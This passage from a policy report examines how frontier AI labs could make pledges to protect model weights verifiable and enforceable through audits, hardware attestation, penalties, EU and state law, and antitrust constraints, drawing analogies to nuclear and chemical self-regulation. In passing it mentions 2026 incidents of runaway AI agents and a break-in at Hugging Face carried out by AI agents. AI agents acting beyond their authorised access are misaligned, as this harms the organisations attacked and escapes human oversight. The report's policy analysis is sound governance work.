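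- **Enforcement.** Companies need something to lose, such as money, a licence, a contract or their reputation. Regulators used these penalties sparingly and usually gave a company time to fix the problem first.

Responsible Care shows why the elements have to work together. It had a capable trade association from the start but lacked precise requirements, outside checks and a credible penalty. The association added outside checks in 2005, and researchers found no measurable improvement in emissions or accidents.

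There is better evidence that the four elements explain compliance than that they explain security. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on how well the regulated companies protected themselves to say which approach produced the strongest security. Legal requirements can also lapse. Congress let the authority for the chemical anti-terrorism rules expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

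### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Companies covered | Does one failure hurt the rest? | Can outsiders see a failure? | Who can exclude a company? | Regulator in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 130 members in 1990, in King and Lenox's sample | Yes, through public opinion | Accidents and reported emissions, yes | The association, but only from itself | For pollution, not for the code |
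| Nuclear power | 27 members in 2007 | Yes, severely | A serious accident, yes | The NRC, with pressure from the insurer | NRC |
| Payment cards | A vast number | Partly, through fraud losses | Often, once thieves use the cards | Banks and card networks | Small role |
| Electricity | Many | Yes, physically | Yes, within minutes | Nobody during the voluntary period | Federal regulator, with real power since 2005 |
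| Stockbroking | Thousands | Partly, through lost trust | Sometimes, but fraud can stay hidden | FINRA | SEC |
| Frontier AI | Six in the Accord | Partly | Theft may stay secret for years | Nobody | No federal inspector of weight security |

Nuclear power looks like the closest match because it also has few companies, and a handful of labs could inspect one another far more easily than thousands of shops could. King and Lenox give the small number of operators as one reason the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may have succeeded, but they add that regulation limited competition between them. In INPO's early years, a utility that closed a reactor for an extra month of repairs didn't usually lose its customers to the utility in the next state, whereas a lab that delays a model by a month might lose customers to another lab. Nuclear operators have since begun to compete in some areas,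 and INPO reported in 2007 that they still agreed on the need to share safety information. INPO also includes every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States, while several strong AI developers, including some in China, are outside the labs' pledges.

The labs share only some of the consequences of each other's security failures. Governments may well respond to one lab's disaster with rules for all of them, as the incidents with runaway agents in 2026 suggested. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. But a theft from OpenAI could also send worried customers to Anthropic, whereas Three Mile Island gave no nuclear operator a similar chance to gain customers.

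Relying on a shared reputation has another problem. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were protecting the public's opinion of them rather than clean air, and a trade association can improve that opinion without improving anything else. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch can't rely on publicity, because it doesn't bring back the fish. Labs are somewhere in between, because a theft harms them directly but damages their reputation only if it becomes public.

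All five analogies are weakest on secrecy. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody publishes comparable figures on the security of model weights. Toxic gas leaks make people ill and grid failures cause blackouts, but a theft of weights may go unnoticed. Card fraud is a closer comparison because it also involves data theft, but thieves usually have to use stolen card numbers to profit from them, which gives banks something to trace. A spy service could use stolen weights without leaving such a trail.

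INPO tracked early signs of trouble at nuclear plants, such as automatic shutdowns and failing equipment, to find the dangerous plants before a meltdown. A lab could similarly gauge its risk of theft before any theft occurred by counting the people able to copy its weights or measuring how long a hired team of attackers stays unnoticed. These measures would be less reliable than the nuclear ones, however, because thieves, unlike equipment failures, seek out the worst-guarded lab and change methods when one stops working.

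No organisation can exclude a careless lab the way a card network can exclude a shop. Cloud providers could refuse to serve one, but Google runs its own data centres, and the other large providers have commercial ties to leading labs. Insurers might charge careless labs more, as they do careless nuclear plants, if they had inspection reports to base prices on. Without FINRA's legal backing, SAFA would be closer to Responsible Care, unless membership came to matter to someone labs depend on. Competition law may also limit the founders' options, since it often restricts how far companies can jointly punish a rival.

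AI also differs from most of these industries in timing. The nuclear, chemical and electricity schemes each followed a disaster that no one could deny, and Congress gave NERC its powers only after a second great blackout. The nearest equivalent in AI so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, and the labs' new commitments since then have mostly concerned how models behave. If the first theft of a frontier model's weights stays secret, it won't prompt a standard for protecting them.

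## What could make breaking a security pledge visible and costly?

A theft of model weights can stay secret, so anyone checking a security pledge has to examine the lab's defences before a theft happens. Outsiders can do this in several ways, but nearly all require the lab's cooperation or a law that compels it. Penalties are scarcer, and those that exist in the United States today mostly punish a company for describing its security falsely, not for having weak security.

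### What an outsider can check

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Whether the lab has a rule for each measure | Whether staff follow the rule |
| Configuration audit | Who can read or copy the weights on the systems examined | Copies on systems nobody listed, and changes after the visit |
| Penetration test | A way in that hired attackers found | Ways in that they had no time, skill or permission to try |
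| Continuous monitoring | Known software flaws, altered settings, unusual transfers | Unknown flaws, and staff who misuse access they are allowed to have |
| Whistleblower reports | Exceptions that never reach a document | Lapses that nobody notices or dares to report |
| Hardware checks | That a machine met agreed conditions before it could decrypt the weights | Copies held elsewhere, and chips whose secret keys an attacker has extracted |

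Documents are the easiest evidence to provide, but also the weakest. According to Mitch and colleagues, the US health department relied for years mainly on organisations' own assessments of whether they complied with HIPAA, the health records law, and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In 2024 its inspector general concluded that even the audits were too narrow to show how well organisations protected those records.

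An auditor checking a lab for SL3 could ask for the list of people allowed to copy the weights, compare it with the access system's records and interview some of the people on it. Checking a random sample is likely to reveal widespread violations but can easily miss a single one. If an auditor inspects 20 of a lab's 200 storage systems at random and 20 of the 200 break the rules, the auditor has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10 per cent. A lab that quietly exempts one urgent project would therefore probably pass.

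Penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, can find weaknesses that no checklist mentions. Mitch and colleagues suggest using teams from the NSA or CISA, which already test defence contractors for free. Those teams know more about state attackers than most commercial testers.

Monitoring covers the months between visits. Mitch and colleagues sketch a government scheme in which labs would report serious incidents within 72 hours, submit regular scans for known software flaws and file a quarterly report on smaller incidents, including how long the lab took to notice and respond. The nuclear regulator uses similar indicators to choose which plants to inspect more closely. But the lab supplies the data, so its reports would omit any server missing from its inventory.

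Employees are the people most likely to know about that server. Mitch and colleagues propose letting them report confidentially to the regulator, banning retaliation, and allowing a report to trigger an inspection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already protects some whistleblowers, mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A database engineer who finds a stray copy of the weights might not be protected.

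### Locking weights to approved machines

Hardware could provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty at the time of a visit. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing. A lab encrypts its weights and signs a list of conditions a machine must meet before it can decrypt them. Starting the model then takes four steps:

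1. The machine asks a key broker, a separate service that controls the decryption key, for a random challenge that works only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, signs a statement combining that challenge with a fingerprint of the running software and a temporary key for receiving secrets.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the statement is fresh.
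4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that machine, running that software, can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

OPAQUE reports that the exchange worked on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with made-up evidence, so its 91 tests check the software's logic but not the hardware. If an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, a forged signature looks the same as a genuine one, and better software can't fix this. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

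Records from a system like this could show a rival or an auditor that a model ran only where it should, without revealing the weights. But a careless lab could set weak conditions for where the model may run. The records also cover only machines that ask for the key, so they would not include a copy that an engineer made before the lab encrypted the file. OPAQUE designed the standard for weights sent to customers' computers, so using it as evidence for a pledge about the lab's own research servers would take further work.

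### How an audit can create risk

A thorough audit produces a ranked list of a lab's weaknesses, which an attacker would want, so the auditor's staff, laptops and offices need almost as much protection as the lab. Testing can also leave tools or open accounts behind. A lab may ask for a vague report if it fears a frank one would be quoted in a lawsuit.

Sharing one auditor doesn't clearly reduce the risk from leaks. Suppose each audit firm has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its files to a spy. If one firm audits six labs, there is a 2 per cent chance that all six reports leak. If six firms audit one lab each, the chance that at least one report leaks is about 11 per cent, although the average number of leaked reports is the same. A spy who wants any frontier model would prefer the six separate firms. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor.

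Labs can limit the danger of an audit without giving it up. Auditors can read records on the lab's premises and take away only a pass or fail for each measure. Hired attackers can try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, so nobody has to touch the real ones. Auditors can check who has access to the decryption keys without holding the keys themselves. Rivals and the public learn less this way, but they would need only a list of failed measures to know that a lab had broken its pledge.

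### Which penalties exist

A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the lapses that nobody catches. Suppose a lab saves $200 million a year by skipping SL4, and inspectors would catch the lapse one time in three. The penalty would have to exceed $600 million to make skipping SL4 unprofitable on average.

No certification for weight security exists yet, so a lab can't lose one for breaking its pledge. Federal purchasing rules come closer to a working penalty, because FedRAMP can suspend or withdraw its approval of a cloud provider that doesn't meet its requirements. However, Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved clouds while the labs' internal development systems remain outside the full set of controls. The rules therefore do little to protect the research servers where the newest weights are kept. Agencies can also undermine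 a sanction if they are reluctant to give up a model they depend on. Some have already used cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't approved when approvals took too long.

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to recover money from some contractors that misstated their cybersecurity. It could do the same to a lab that misstated how well it protects its model weights, but only if the lab's government contract promised a level of protection.

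Cloud providers could require a minimum level of security in their contracts with AI labs and cut off service to any lab that fell below it. No provider is publicly known to have done this, and providers' commercial ties to the labs give them a reason not to.

Insurance does little to penalize a lab for breaking a security pledge, because cyber policies usually pay for investigating a break-in and for claims by affected customers, but seldom for the lost value of a company's own trade secrets. An insurer therefore loses little when someone copies the weights, and has little reason to charge a careless lab more. The nuclear industry's insurer, by contrast, charges badly run plants more. AI insurers would have more reason to do the same if labs had to insure against the harm a stolen model does to other people.

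Someone harmed by a stolen model could sue the lab for negligence. The victim would have to show that the attacker used that lab's model, that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it, and that the lab's security was unreasonably weak. Courts often look to industry standards to decide what is reasonable, so a written floor would make it easier to prove that a lab below it had unreasonably weak security. Lawyers may advise labs not to sign one for that reason.

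The penalty for false statements is probably the most usable today. The FTC has acted for many years against companies that mislead customers about how they protect data, and companies that sell shares are accountable to investors for what they tell them. A promise as loose as the one from 2023 would be hard to prove false, but a lab that certified specific SL3 measures it didn't have could be shown to have made a false statement.

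### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to organise checks and penalties and rated each. In the last column, "high" means an option imposes little on companies.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Spares industry from burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
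| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

**Government standards.** Congress would pass a law giving an agency in the Commerce Department the power to inspect and punish labs. Labs would fall into tiers based on how much computing they used to train their models. Those above 10²⁶ calculations would have to plan for attacks by foreign states and undergo government penetration tests, while those below 10²³ could vouch for their own security. In the researchers' illustrative scale, a critical failure brings a fine of at least $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million a day. At that rate, a lab would have to refuse to comply for about four months before it had paid the $600 million in the earlier example. The researchers also suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, perhaps 2 per cent.

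Under an authorisation scheme for federal use, agencies would buy AI only from developers that met a security tier set by the sensitivity of the government's data. The lowest tier corresponds to anything from SL1 to SL3, the middle one to SL4 and the highest to SL5. This would protect the government as a customer better than it would protect the public from model theft. A lab could sell the government a personnel tool at the lowest tier while its most dangerous model stayed outside the scheme.

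Under industry certification, a consortium would have separate committees to write the rules, decide on certificates, settle disputes and approve auditors. A developer would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit, and the consortium would then enter the result in a public register.

Mitch and colleagues expect the consortium's rules to be lenient because companies can stay out, and may do so if they fear falling behind foreign rivals. The consortium's main way to enforce its rules is to publish failures, but this may also deter companies from joining.

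They also offer the counterargument that engineers at the labs may know which measures stop the most theft for the least money, and that a harder measure isn't always a better one. This seems more persuasive at SL2 and SL3 than at SL4, where the necessary steps are expensive whoever designs them. Their assessment of the burden is also less settled than the table suggests, since they rate the burden of certification as moderate in a more detailed comparison in the same study.

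**Self-regulation with government help.** Officials would help write standards, share intelligence about attackers, lend penetration testers and give labs access to government vetting of staff. On its own, this creates no minimum, which explains the low ratings. It could still support a floor by making one easier to meet. For example, access to federal vetting would remove one obstacle to the highest levels.

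### Do existing laws reach model weights?

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the equipment that holds it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, and the list must include outside criminals and insiders. The code lists measures for protecting unreleased weights and allows substitutes that achieve the same purpose. Signatories must report a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

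OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Meta refused to sign, but must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine these companies from August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection were one in three, the average cost of a maximum fine would be $500 million, more than the $200 million the lab in the example saves. The Commission may well never impose the maximum.

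The EU rules have two gaps. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so a model can lose its protection as open models catch up. The Act mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and these may be the ones spies want most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It may not make materially false statements about how it follows the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

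SB 53 doesn't require any particular level of security, and it lets companies redact details that would endanger their security. Its duty to report incidents is also narrower than the European one, because it covers the theft of model weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model and no one was known to have been hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft as that kind of incident.

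New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. How much Illinois's SB 315 or any later state law helps depends largely on whether it specifies a minimum level of protection and whether it requires developers to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

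No federal law sets a security floor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* described two bipartisan efforts in September 2026. One is a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The other, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, would require safeguards for advanced models and give the government a role in testing and oversight. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quoted Chris Lehane of OpenAI as saying the company would support "whatever we can get through". The descriptions of both efforts concern catastrophic risk in general and don't mention a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

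### Does law replace a voluntary floor?

A weak law could end the companies' 2023 promises, which they meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. But the laws passed so far take much of their content from voluntary standards. California enforces what each company writes in its own framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. They can be fined for missing a precise commitment, but it is hard to show that they broke a promise of "robust" protection.

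A common floor would remove much of that temptation. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a dated list of SL3 measures and each copied the list into its published framework, California's attorney general could fine any of them for failing to follow it. Legislatures would not have to write a security standard, and SAFA would not need powers of its own.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a lab could still legally abandon the pledge, but not in secret. For labs in an assurance game, being sure of hearing about a rival's change could be enough to keep them in the pledge. A $1 million fine is trivial to a lab that would rather be ahead than protected.

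Law is therefore more likely to support a voluntary floor than to make it unnecessary, and that support matters more as the floor becomes more expensive to meet. A floor at SL4 would need penalties closer to the European ones, imposed by a body with the right to inspect.

### When rivals agree on costly conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to it. An agreement on security could fall on either side, depending on its wording:

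- "Each member will keep its weights at SL3 and publish the result of its audit" resembles an ordinary technical standard. Each lab still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge.
- "No member will train a larger model until every member reaches SL4" uses security as the reason for a joint delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat coordinated commitments to slow development as agreements to restrict output.
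- "Members will not do business with a lab that falls below SL3" punishes defection effectively, but could look like a boycott of a competitor.

A good purpose doesn't settle whether an agreement is legal under antitrust law. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs would therefore do better to argue that a security floor improves competition, for example by protecting the research that each has paid for, than that safety outweighs competition.

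The companies disagree about whether they need special permission to discuss safety with each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Justice Department, at least, had not heard from them by 17 September, according to Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division.

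The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking in a personal capacity, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Woodward was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered a meeting to any lab with a concern, and that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI.

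In that guidance, issued in 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or plans. The same distinction suits a security floor. Labs could compare methods for stopping intruders with fairly little legal risk, but they should be more careful about telling each other that a security upgrade will delay a model until March. An auditor who sees every lab's schedule and reports only whether each lab passed would help them avoid sharing their plans.

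A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that lawmakers had folded the bill into the annual defence bill. As described, it would not protect an agreement among companies to meet a minimum standard.

Even supportive officials can't rule out private lawsuits. On 18 September, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for "coordinated pacing" and rival executives' endorsements of it. The filing shows how quickly public support for a shared restraint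 can lead to a lawsuit, though it isn't evidence that any agreement existed. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can normally collect three times their losses.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial antitrust protection. Registered joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason and, in most cases, are liable only for single damages. A 2004 amendment extended this relief to standards bodies that are open and balanced, but not to the companies that take part in them. SAFA might qualify if it admitted more than its three founders, but the founders would still lack this protection.

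Few of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted an antitrust exemption. Most thought current law could handle genuine safety cooperation, and several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One thought a standards organisation could work within current law. A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, although courts may find the department's reasoning persuasive. Three labs would have a fairly easy case to put to the department if they had a written list of security measures, set no common release dates and let any developer join.
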